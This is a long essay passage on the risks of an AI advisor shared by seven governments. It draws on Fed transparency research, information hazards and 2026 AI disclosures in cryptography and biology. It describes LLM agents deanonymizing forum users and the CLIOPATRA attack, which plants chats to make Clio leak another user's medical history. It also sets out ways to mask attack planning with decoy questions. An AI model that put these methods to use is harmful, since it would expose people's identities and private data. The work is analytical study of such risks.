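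AI has made it cheap to identify people from what they write. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed the direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 people on an internet forum. AI agents with web search correctly identified 67% of them, for $1 to $4 each, and about nine in ten of the agents' guesses were right. These people were easier to find than most because they had linked their forum accounts to their real names. In a harder test, the agents identified 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews, as far as the researchers could verify. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) had earlier linked 6 of 24 of these interviews to specific published works.

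Lermen and colleagues note that when few of the people in a search have a true match, most guesses will be wrong. This low base rate partly protects anonymous writers on the open internet, but not the seven members who share an advisor, because one of them certainly asked the question.

Publishing the entries in random order would be risky too. In CITP Blog's *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* (2026), Max Springer describes how he used AI tools and public records to work out the original order of 1.5 million shuffled ballots from a Georgia primary. It took him a few hours, although he is not a security researcher. The flaw in the shuffling software had been publicly known since 2022, but some states had not installed the fix.

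### What Flyorov learned from missing articles

Readers can also learn from what is missing. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves. Two years later Flyorov, by then an army lieutenant, got hold of recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons in secret. He wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb.

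The censors hid the findings, but the gap in publication was easy to see. TIME reported during the war that American scientific publications had adopted voluntary censorship. The Physical Review, a leading physics journal, was appearing once a month instead of twice because so little new research wasn't secret.

Flyorov was right, but the silence alone could not have proved it, because physicists who had left their laboratories to work on radar would also have published less. The Soviet leadership had better evidence from its spies. *Bomb geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, recounts that they reported on the British and American bomb effort soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. The army released Flyorov from the front in 1943.

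If a member asks about reactor fuel every month for three years and then stops, it may have finished its reactor or moved the work to a private system. The other members would notice the gap in any log that included names and subjects, even if they could not read the answers.

### The dispute over a CRISPR-like system

Whoever runs the advisor can read questions that other members cannot. A dispute in autumn 2026 showed that a user can become suspicious of the operator on very little evidence.

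On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA data for 21 hours and found a repeating pattern beside a known enzyme in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The layout resembled part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool, but nobody knew what the new system did. Anthropic said its scientists had given only high-level direction.

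Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told The New York Times that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known of the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published this work but had shared some of it with Claude while using the model to write code and draft manuscripts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports his worry that Anthropic had trained later models on that information. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

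In October Mestre told CNN that the two findings were "essentially the same". Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more likely that prior knowledge and human direction had played a larger part than the company suggested.

The resemblance is weak evidence of a leak. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that many researchers knew about these systems. If several groups could find the pattern in DNA databases, the agents could have found it without seeing anyone's drafts. Outsiders still cannot check Anthropic's denial against its training data. Mestre said he would stop using Claude anyway, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026).

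A member that suspected the host of a shared advisor could react in the same way. An encrypted log with dated commitments would let the member prove that it had an idea first, without publishing the idea. Only inspectors with access to the training data could check whether the host had trained a new model on the member's questions.

### What AI companies learn from their logs

AI companies already search their users' questions for signs of misuse and publish some of what they find. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts used by hackers linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Microsoft reported that the Russian group had asked about satellite communications and radar imaging, and thought this might relate to the war in Ukraine. Many engineers ask about radar, but these questions were informative because Microsoft was already tracking the group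 and knew who had asked them.

In 2024 Anthropic also described a way to learn from conversations without having staff read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, use AI models for each step:

1. One model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. The system groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
3. Another model gives each remaining group a title and a short description.
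4. A final model removes any description that still contains private information.

On 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of Clio's descriptions of conversation groups contained private data. Clio costs only about $49 per 100,000 conversations. It helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam, which no single conversation would have revealed. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio offers no formal guarantee of privacy.

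In *CLIOPATRA*, outside researchers Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) later planted chats in a local copy of Clio to make its summaries expose another user's conversation. Knowing the target's age, gender and one symptom, they learned the person's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and almost none of their identifications were wrong. The medical chats were artificial, and the attack worked less often when the system analysed more conversations.

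Anthropic has renamed the system Anthropic Insights, and in August 2026 it presented a pilot that lets outside researchers run studies with it. Anthropic reported that outside testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that those tests did not consider that researchers, or people they know, could plant conversations to read the results.

A shared advisor would have a more basic problem, because Clio protects individuals by grouping them with many others, and the advisor would serve only seven governments. If the service reported only subjects that at least three members had asked about, it would hide a plot by one of them. If it reported every subject, members could work out what another had asked by subtraction. For example, if it reported 12 questions about bank runs and six members found that they had asked nine in total, they would know that the seventh had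 asked three.

### Decoys, split questions and go-betweens

Members that knew what their questions revealed might stop asking some because others were watching, and would try to disguise the rest. The simplest disguise is to add decoy questions. Member A could ask about the currencies of all six other members, or ask every month how to rescue a bank, whether or not one was in trouble.

Decoy questions would protect honest members but ruin the log's value as a warning of attack. Suppose that, in the ordinary month of the earlier example, peaceful members asked so many decoys that the chance of a suspicious run rose from 4% to 40%. The chance of attack after such a run would then fall from 2% to 0.2%, and the log would produce about 34 false alarms a year.

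A member could try to hide its real questions among decoys. TrackMeNot, a browser extension from 2006, did this for web searches by adding random ones. Peddinti and Saxena showed in 2010 that a search engine with a short history of the user's searches could tell the real searches from the random ones with standard machine-learning software. A government could have its own AI write more plausible decoys, complete with follow-up questions. If the number of questions were limited, each decoy would leave the member with one fewer real question, but the limit would also restrict members with an emergency.

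A decoy can also mislead a particular reader. In the fishing dispute, Member B could ask for advice as though its fleet needed 55,000 tonnes to survive, when it needed 40,000. If Member C believed the log, it might offer B more. Once governments suspected such tricks, they would also give less weight to honest questions.

Splitting a plan into small questions takes A little effort, but if the log includes names, every question is listed under A's, and other members may use their AI systems to put the pieces together. Asking through an ally hides A's name, but the ally then learns what A wants to know and can tell others or sell the information. If the attack took place, the victim might blame the ally, so few governments would ask on A's behalf without knowing the purpose. A private company in A's territory would be easier to use if the members allowed companies to ask questions.

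A careful attacker could avoid asking questions that would look suspicious in the log. If only 2% of attackers asked such questions, compared with 4% of peaceful members, a member that asked them would be about half as likely to be planning an attack as one that did not.

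## How people ask and argue when the record will be published

A government that expects others to read its questions may decide not to ask some of them, and nobody can count the ones it leaves out. The records of the US Federal Reserve, America's central bank, provide closely related evidence. They show experts arguing when they thought their words were private, and many of the same experts arguing once they knew the public would read them.

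### The transcripts that members did not know about

The Fed sets interest rates through its Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which meets eight times a year. Seven of the 19 members are governors, who work in Washington, and the other 12 are the presidents of regional banks. All 19 speak, but only 12 of them vote at any one meeting.

From the 1970s, Fed staff taped FOMC meetings to help them write the minutes. They typed out nearly every word and kept the typescripts, then recorded over the tapes. Members believed that no full record survived, and most learned of the typescripts only during a conference call on 15 October 1993, when a congressman, Henry Gonzalez, was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts five years after each meeting (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017, *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*). In February 1995 it formally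 extended the rule to future meetings.

Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chair, warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements" because members would no longer risk voicing half-formed ideas.

Economists value this episode because Congress forced the change and most committee members didn't expect it. But it is one change in one committee, so it is easy to mistake other changes around 1993 for effects of publication. The record was also published after five years, too late for investors to profit much from it, so members mainly had to worry about their reputations. Members who share an advisor with an open record would also have to worry about how rivals might use a question the same day.

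### Disagreeing with the chair

For *The FOMC*, Meade (2005) read the transcripts and coded what each member said about interest rates. She found that members dissented in 7.5% of official votes but disagreed about 30% of the time in internal discussion. She notes that the US Supreme Court had a similar gap in the late 1800s, with 9% dissent in published decisions and 40% in private conference.

Meade and Stasavage used these data for the 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997 in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008). Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members responded, and the committee then voted. Meade and Stasavage found that members were less likely to speak against his proposal after 1993, even when they controlled for economic conditions and the Fed's own inflation forecasts. They found no such change in the votes, as expected, since the Fed had always published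 those.

The raw counts are less tidy. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, compared the four years before 1993 with the four years after it, counting only voting members:

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 32 | 32 |
| Spoken dissents | 48 | 27 |
| Spoken dissents by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Dissenting votes | 35 | 13 |
| Dissenting votes by governors | 16 | 2 |
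| Spoke against the chair but voted with him | 27 | 16 |

Dissenting votes fell by 63%, more than spoken dissents, which fell by 44%. Since the votes were public all along, something besides the transcripts probably made the committee more agreeable. The political scientists Gardner and Woolley suggest that new members may have been more moderate and that Greenspan may have worked harder for agreement. Easier decisions probably don't explain the change, because Swank and colleagues found that the committee changed its interest rate ten times in the second period and only five times in the first.

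Publication did not permanently end dissent either. Lacker's *Governance and Diversity* (2024) reports that governors' dissenting votes virtually disappeared in the late 1990s, but that regional presidents often dissented during and after the 2007–2009 recession.

A shared advisor would not be anyone's boss, so its users would have less reason to defer to it than Fed officials had to defer to Greenspan. They might still hesitate to challenge its answers on the record, because an official who wrongly claimed that a superhuman system had made a mistake would look foolish in front of six other governments.

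### More numbers, fewer questions

Hansen and colleagues used software to measure how members spoke between 1989 and 1997, following the 19 people who were on the committee when the transcripts came to light. They analyzed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members describe the economy, usually after weeks of preparation. In the second, they respond to the chair's proposal, with more room to improvise.

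After 1993 the second part became more like a series of speeches. The average member spoke 30% more words and used 45% more numbers, but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. The Fed also began lightly editing its transcripts after 1993 and may have removed short interruptions, which could explain some of the drop in statements and questions.

Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans to separate the effect of publication from other changes. Publication should affect newcomers more because they have more to prove, while a change in the economy should affect both groups. The researchers report the difference between a newcomer and a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed.

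In the prepared part of the meeting, newcomers' use of numbers rose by 48% relative to veterans', and they raised a wider range of subjects. Hansen and colleagues call this discipline, meaning that people prepare more when others will judge their work. In the discussion of the chair's proposal, newcomers' statements fell by 34% and their questions by 52%, relative to veterans'. Newcomers also kept to a narrower set of subjects and became slightly more likely to agree with Greenspan, which is evidence of conformity. When the researchers repeated the test as if the change had happened in October 1990, almost all of these effects disappeared.

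They then asked which effect was stronger, by measuring whether colleagues took up the subjects a member had raised. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, and their influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 2% to 12%, depending on the measure. Hansen and colleagues conclude that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity. These measures can show that Greenspan talked about the same subjects as a newcomer, but not that the newcomer was right, and Hansen and colleagues do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

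A finance ministry that expected other governments to read its question would probably check its figures more carefully too. But good advice on a bank rescue depends on follow-up questions, such as what to do if depositors withdraw money twice as fast as expected. If officials behaved like the Fed's newcomers, they would send the advisor a well-researched opening question and then ask too few follow-up questions.

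### Whether the arguments and decisions got worse

Gardner and Woolley looked for harm to members' reasoning by counting the sentences in every transcript from 1978 to 2007 that contained words and phrases people use when giving reasons. Publication had no significant effect on the share of such sentences in either direction, once they allowed for the chair, the economy and other factors. The share was higher after 1993 (18.6%) than before (14.3%), but the rise had begun in 1987, when Greenspan became chair. Members did use fewer contractions, such as "I'm" and "don't", right after the 1993 change, but that effect mostly wore off.

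Counting such words is a rough test, because a member who reads out a prepared argument may use many of them without having listened to anyone.

Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to estimate whether members gave the right advice, using 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. In their model, the economy is either in a boom, which calls for higher interest rates, or in a recession, which calls for lower ones. Each member has imperfect information, may lean towards high or low rates, and wants to look like an expert. The researchers inferred the state of the economy from forecasts and the pattern of recommendations, then estimated how often members would have been right with and without publication.

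Members did better in recessions when they expected publication, and better in booms when they expected secrecy. Iaryczower and colleagues weighted the two states by how likely each was and found that publication gave better results throughout the period. The main reason is that members with a strong leaning hid it to look impartial. Members who usually wanted high rates became more willing to recommend low ones, and vice versa.

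These results depend on what the model counts as a mistake. Someone who worried much more about inflation than unemployment could accept every estimate and still prefer secrecy, because secrecy does better in booms. The model also correctly predicts only about 70% of individual recommendations, reduces each decision to two options, and leaves out the extra preparation that Hansen and colleagues found.

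The four studies reach different conclusions partly because they measure different things. A member can agree with the chair more often, read from a script, give just as many reasons, and still be right more often. The studies also cover different periods. Meade and Stasavage compared a few years on either side of 1993, all under Greenspan, so their study could not detect the earlier rise in reasoning that Gardner and Woolley found.

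The two studies also differ on who conformed. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that publication made governors conform more and regional presidents less. Hansen and colleagues found stronger results when they studied only the presidents. Both could be right if new presidents conformed more while experienced ones spoke more freely, but neither study settles this.

After 1993 the presidents' recommendations followed unemployment in their own regions more closely. Under secrecy there had been no clear link. Where unemployment was about three percentage points below the national average, the typical president recommended a rate 0.14 points above the one the committee adopted, and where it was about three points above the average, 0.14 points below. If the whole world could read a shared advisor's log, ministers might likewise ask questions to please voters at home. A log that only member governments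 could read would give them less reason to do so.

### The meeting before the meeting

Greenspan had also predicted that members would start settling matters privately before the recorded meeting. Swank and colleagues built a model of why they might do this.

A committee of three experts must decide whether to change an interest rate. Some are able and always judge correctly. The rest do no better than a coin toss, and no expert knows which kind they are. The committee should make the change only if all three favour it. The public cannot check whether a decision was right, so it judges the experts by what it sees them do.

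If a is the share of experts who are able, the public's estimate that a given member is able becomes

a(1 + 2a + a²) / (1 + 3a²) after a change, and

a(7 − 2a − a²) / (7 − 3a²) if the rate stays the same.

When half of all experts are able, a is 0.5. The first formula gives 0.5 × 2.25 / 1.75, or 0.64, and the second gives 0.5 × 5.75 / 6.25, or 0.46. Counting gives the same results. In 1,000 decisions, all three experts favour a change about 219 times, and a given member is able in 141 of these. In the other 781 decisions, that member is able only 359 times. The public learns from a change that all three agreed, and able experts agree more often than people tossing coins. If the rate stays the same, the experts may have disagreed.

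This can distort decisions behind closed doors. A committee that cares enough about its reputation will sometimes make a change that only two of its members believe in, to gain the extra 0.18. If the public could read everything, this trick would stop working, because the public would judge members by their arguments instead of the decision:

| What the public sees | Estimated chance that a member is able |
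|---|---|
| Closed meeting, the rate changes | 0.64 |
| Closed meeting, the rate stays the same | 0.46 |
| Published debate, all three agree | 0.64 |
| Published debate, the member is one of a majority of two | 0.50 |
| Published debate, the member is alone | 0.17 |

In the model, a fully published debate always leads to the right decision given what the experts know. But it is very hard on the member who ends up alone, so members have a reason to talk beforehand.

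Suppose two governors disagree and a regional president will join them at the recorded meeting. If both governors say what they think, the one the president sides with gets 0.50 and the other gets 0.17, so each can expect about 0.33 on average. If they meet first and agree to say the same thing, each gets 0.64 when the president agrees with them and 0.50 when he doesn't, an average of 0.57. These figures assume the public doesn't suspect that the governors agreed beforehand on what to say.

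Publishing the official meeting achieves nothing if everyone attends the private one. If some members are missing, the public learns a little more about the differences between those who attended and those who didn't, but the decision may be worse than under secrecy. In some versions of the example, two favourable opinions out of three are enough to justify a change. The absent president's opinion should then be decisive when the governors disagree, but they have already formed a majority by the time he speaks.

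The FOMC's record fits this account fairly well. Spoken dissents by governors, who work in the same building, fell by 71%, while those by regional presidents fell by 29%. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that Greenspan used to visit the governors one by one before meetings. Later the governors discussed policy among themselves the day before, without the presidents, and Meyer found these talks a truer exchange of ideas than the official meeting. But Meyer arrived after the 1993 change, so his memoir cannot show that such talks were rarer before it.

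Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can change one rule and hold the rest constant. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes (2018) gave committee members private information of varying quality and a reason to appear competent. Depending on the committee, observers saw only the decision, the decision and the votes, or the decision, the votes and the discussion. Transparency made members worse at pooling what they knew, although they revealed more than theory predicted. The participants had much less at stake than a central banker or a minister, and they could not talk privately beforehand.

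A government's ministries could argue in private over what to ask, perhaps with help from a private AI system, and then send the shared advisor one polished question. The other members would read the government's agreed position but learn little about its doubts or alternatives.

### Closed consultations at the UN Security Council

States already do something similar at the United Nations. The Security Council's rules require it to meet in public unless it decides otherwise. Since the 1970s, however, its members have done much of their bargaining in "informal consultations". The UN keeps no official record of these, and states outside the Council cannot attend, even when the Council is discussing their own wars. During most of the 1990s, the Council held more of these consultations than formal meetings. In public meetings, members often read prepared statements about what they have already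 settled.

Diplomats who defend private negotiation say it lets them try out a compromise and give up a position without embarrassing their governments. James Madison defended the secrecy of the 1787 US Constitutional Convention on similar grounds. According to Meade and Stasavage, he thought publicity would have made delegates less willing to say what they believed.

The growth of consultations is weaker evidence than the Fed's transcripts. The Council became much busier after the Cold War and also held more public meetings, so some of the growth reflects a heavier workload. There is also no record of what members would have said in public. But states with a formal duty to meet openly did find a way to avoid doing so. Ministers of the European Union also used lower-level committees to keep disagreements from becoming public, according to research by Stasavage that Swank and colleagues cite.

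A treaty could require members to log every exchange with a shared advisor, and the central service could enforce this, but the treaty could not make members work through their ideas with the advisor. The Council's members also have to negotiate with one another eventually, whereas a government can take a question to its own experts instead of the advisor.

### Searches after the surveillance revelations

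The Fed's members had to attend meetings, so their transcripts show how people speak on the record but not whether they would stay away if they could. Internet searches are more like questions to the advisor, because a person who feels watched can choose not to search.

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a US National Security Agency contractor, that showed how widely the agency monitored the internet. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30% after the revelations, depending on the method of comparison, and Penney found signs of a lasting decline.

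In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google's data on 282 search terms in eleven countries. They had people rate how likely each term was to get a user into trouble with the US government. Searches for the riskier terms fell by a few per cent. Outside the United States, searches on personally sensitive subjects also fell.

The basic weakness of both studies is that everyone learned of the surveillance at the same time, which left no similar group of unaware people for comparison. The Boston Marathon bombing in April may also have raised interest in terrorism just before June, in which case that interest would have fallen anyway. Google's public data show a term's popularity relative to other searches, not how many people typed it. Some users may have moved their questions to a search engine that promised more privacy instead of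 dropping them.

The two estimates differ a lot, but even under the larger one, most people kept reading. The average reader had little to fear, though, because looking up al-Qaeda is legal and an agency watching millions of users would be unlikely to notice any one of them. A government that named its failing bank in a question would know that six rivals would read it. Its officials would also have lawyers and security advisers telling them to be careful. The effect on sensitive questions would therefore probably be larger than it was on these readers, while questions about wheat might hardly change.

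### Keeping rough drafts private

The Bank of England has tried to get the discipline that publication encourages while avoiding the conformity. Its rate-setting committee debates freely on the first day of a meeting, and on the second day members read out prepared explanations of their views. Hansen and colleagues report that in 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first.

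A shared advisor could work in much the same way. A ministry would explore its problem in private and then submit a final question, and the other members would see only that question and its answer. Officials could ask naive questions without embarrassment but would still have to prepare a version fit for others to read. But Member A could get its whole plan for attacking a currency during the private stage and then submit a harmless question. Inspectors would have to read the drafts, so the members would need joint inspection as well as publication.

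How embarrassed officials feel would also depend on whether the log names them. Fed transcripts identify each speaker, but the log might name only the government that asked. An official in a large ministry would then have less personal reputation to protect than a new FOMC member, and so might ask more freely but would also have less reason to prepare well. The government would still worry about what rivals could do with its question. This concern is largely missing at the Fed because FOMC members work for the same institution.

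A long delay before publication would ease that worry. Gardner and Woolley think the Fed's five-year delay was enough to protect deliberation, and many finance ministries would surely ask about a weak bank more freely if nobody could read the question until the crisis was over. But Koroes (2026) reports in *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency* that Robert Hetzel, a former Richmond Fed official, wants the Fed to release transcripts sooner so that the public can hold it to account.

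A five-year delay in publishing a shared advisor's record would protect an attacker as well as an honest asker. In the earlier example, A's 24-month head start would be over long before the other members could read what it had asked.

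## Which answers are dangerous to publish

A health ministry may ask in good faith how a new virus could spread, and receive an answer that would also help someone spread it. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A shared advisor would probably create such hazards more often than most institutions, because its answers would be true, new and detailed enough to use.

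### Data, ideas and attention

Some answers are dangerous because of their details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. Bostrom calls these data hazards. An idea hazard is dangerous even without details. For example, the bombing of Hiroshima showed every government that an atomic bomb could work, which no rival programme had been sure of before. An attention hazard draws attention to a danger that people could already have found. For example, a weakness in a common type of water pump may sit unread in a manual for thirty years, until six governments see that a seventh has asked about it.

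Deleting the details from an answer addresses only the data hazard. Suppose the members announce that the advisor has found a way to disable a type of power station, but withhold the method. Engineers elsewhere now know that a method exists, so they can justify spending money and computing power on searching for it.

Answers that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together, even if no member is hostile. One member asks which transformers in a power grid are hardest to replace, another asks how long a factory takes to build one, and a third asks which substations carry the most load in a cold winter. A stranger who reads all three answers has much of what they need to start planning a blackout of a city. A filter that checks each answer separately would pass them all. Checking combinations is harder, because 10,000 answers make about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three.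 Even an AI system would have to guess which groups to examine closely.

### Leaks and the number of readers

The members could let only their own governments read a dangerous answer. How well this works depends on how many people can read it. Suppose each reader independently has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking it, through carelessness, a bribe or a stolen password. With n readers, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

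| Who reads the answer | Readers | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of a leak in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small group in one government | 20 | 2% | 18% |
| A group of that size in all seven governments | 140 | 13% | 75% |
| About 285 officials in each government | 2,000 | 86% | Almost 100% |

A members-only record is therefore not secret, at least once ministries use it for their daily work. The 0.1% figure is invented, but even if each reader were a tenth as likely to leak, the chance of a leak among 2,000 readers would still be 18% a year.

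Real leaks aren't independent, because a spy looks for the most careless reader, and a single break-in at a shared computer can expose the whole record, however few people are allowed to open it. It also matters who gets the leaked answer, since a rival intelligence service may keep it to itself, but nobody can recall it once it is on the internet.

### When any one member can publish

A member might also release an answer on purpose, because it believes the world should have it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which every member wants only the common good and any one of them can take a step that affects all the others. If each acts on its own judgement, the group will take the step more often than is best, which the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

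Suppose publishing an answer would do more harm than good, and each of the seven members has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking the opposite. If any one member can publish it, the chance that somebody does is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. If publication takes four votes, the chance falls to about 0.3%. By the same arithmetic, letting any one member veto publication would keep too many safe answers confidential.

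*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner may well have paid too much, because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less. Likewise, the member who publishes is the one with the lowest estimate of the harm, and that estimate is more likely than the others to be too low.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, which discourages members from acting alone. A member could follow it by talking to the others first, trusting its own estimate of the danger less, or accepting a vote. Voting helps less if all seven members rely on the advisor's estimate, because they would then tend to make the same mistake.

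The critique *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that even the original paper concedes the historical record does not clearly support the principle. Acting alone against colleagues' judgement can do good, as when an official exposes a secret plan of attack. If publication required four votes, four governments could block an answer that embarrassed them. The model assumes that everyone wants the common good, so it applies better to a dispute about wheat blight than to one about a rival's currency.

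### When publication helps defenders more

A dangerous answer can still be worth publishing if it helps people protect themselves more than it helps attackers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe set out what this depends on. For both attackers and defenders, it matters whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. For defenders, it also matters whether they have the resources to look for a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to distribute to everyone who needs it.

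Software flaws and pathogens come out very differently:

| | A flaw in common software | A more contagious virus |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Often, because many people search for flaws | Less often, because few laboratories do such work |
| Can they use it? | Yes, with ordinary computers | Only with laboratory skills and equipment |
| Can defenders find a solution? | Usually, because the maker can rewrite the code | Perhaps, but a vaccine may take months or years |
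| Can the solution reach everyone? | Within days or weeks, for most users | Only after factories have made it and clinics have given it to billions of people |

The second row favours publishing the virus research, and the other three favour publishing the flaw. The framework does not weight the factors, so two governments could accept the whole table and still disagree.

Shevlane and Dafoe mainly criticised AI researchers for borrowing ideas about publication from computer security, where disclosure often favours defenders. They argued that nobody could assume the same for AI research. The members of a shared advisor could make that mistake on a larger scale, because the advisor would answer questions about both software and biological viruses.

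### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to find out whether the virus could start a human pandemic. Fouchier sent his paper to the journal Science and Kawaoka sent his to Nature. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers.

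In December 2011 the board recommended tiered disclosure: the journals would print the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work, and scientists who needed the full papers would still be able to get them. But nobody had a system for deciding who those scientists were, and American officials ran into legal obstacles when they tried to design one. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which lasted about a year. In February experts meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

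The board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. One board member, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this result. The Dutch government then insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper abroad, and granted one in April. Kawaoka's paper appeared in Nature in May and Fouchier's in Science in June.

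The board changed its mind within about three months, although the experiments were the same. It had clearer manuscripts and new information by then, so the reversal may have been reasonable, but it suggests that a good panel can be quite unsure how dangerous a paper is. The middle tier failed mainly because there was no office to run it, and the members of a shared advisor could set one up beforehand. The review also came late, after both teams had finished their work and Fouchier had described his at a conference.

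### The cryptographic findings of 2026

AI companies faced a similar choice in 2026 about their models' discoveries in cryptography, and they published some of them. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing could not be better, because engineers were replacing older methods and could still choose among the new ones.

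The next results were more alarming. On 16 November Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers its work on lattice cryptography, and on 30 November it published four papers. One described a new quantum attack, and the other three supported the security of lattice systems. CIRG, the panel that reviewed the work, estimated that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer, even against the smallest versions of the two American standards. Publication therefore gave attackers nothing they could use for now, and it showed defenders which kind of lattice to watch. However, CIRG expects others to improve the attack.

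NIST, the agency that sets the American standards, could examine the published results. On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed them and remained confident in its quantum-resistant standards. It urged organisations to adopt them faster, starting with their most critical systems.

Anthropic and OpenAI withheld other findings, which concern cryptography now in use. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that these two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had been privately telling the US government since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 2 December three US agencies made part of this public. *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports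 that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant methods at once.

In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to them, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks. Both now plan to replace the affected cryptography in their own systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

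The warning told people to act but withheld the details of the weaknesses, as supporters of tiered disclosure recommend. A bank can switch to a new encryption method without knowing what is wrong with the old one. But the warning also carried the risks of an idea hazard. The companies wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and that the quantum-resistant standards do not share them, so a rival laboratory can guess where to look and knows that the search can succeed. The companies may have withheld the dates because a rival could use them to estimate how hard the search is.

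### Rumours and the request to pause

The private talks stayed secret for months, but word of the lattice papers got out before their release. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, describes two weeks of rumours, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, a much older and still common method. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* mentions vague posts by employees and researchers who said they had seen the findings. They frightened the public by revealing that a secret existed, though apparently not what it was.

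Some of the rumours started without a leak. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks much of the early talk came from a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that AI companies were keeping such discoveries secret. Waiting to publish is harder when thousands of people are already guessing, but Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argues that responsible communication sometimes requires it, and notes that a mathematical breakthrough need not break any cryptographic system.

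The US government also wanted to control the research itself. According to a Reuters story in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. The story relies on two anonymous sources. VandeHei was not sure that every company had complied, and the joint statement does not announce a pause. He reports that one reason for the request was a fear that China might steal the work.

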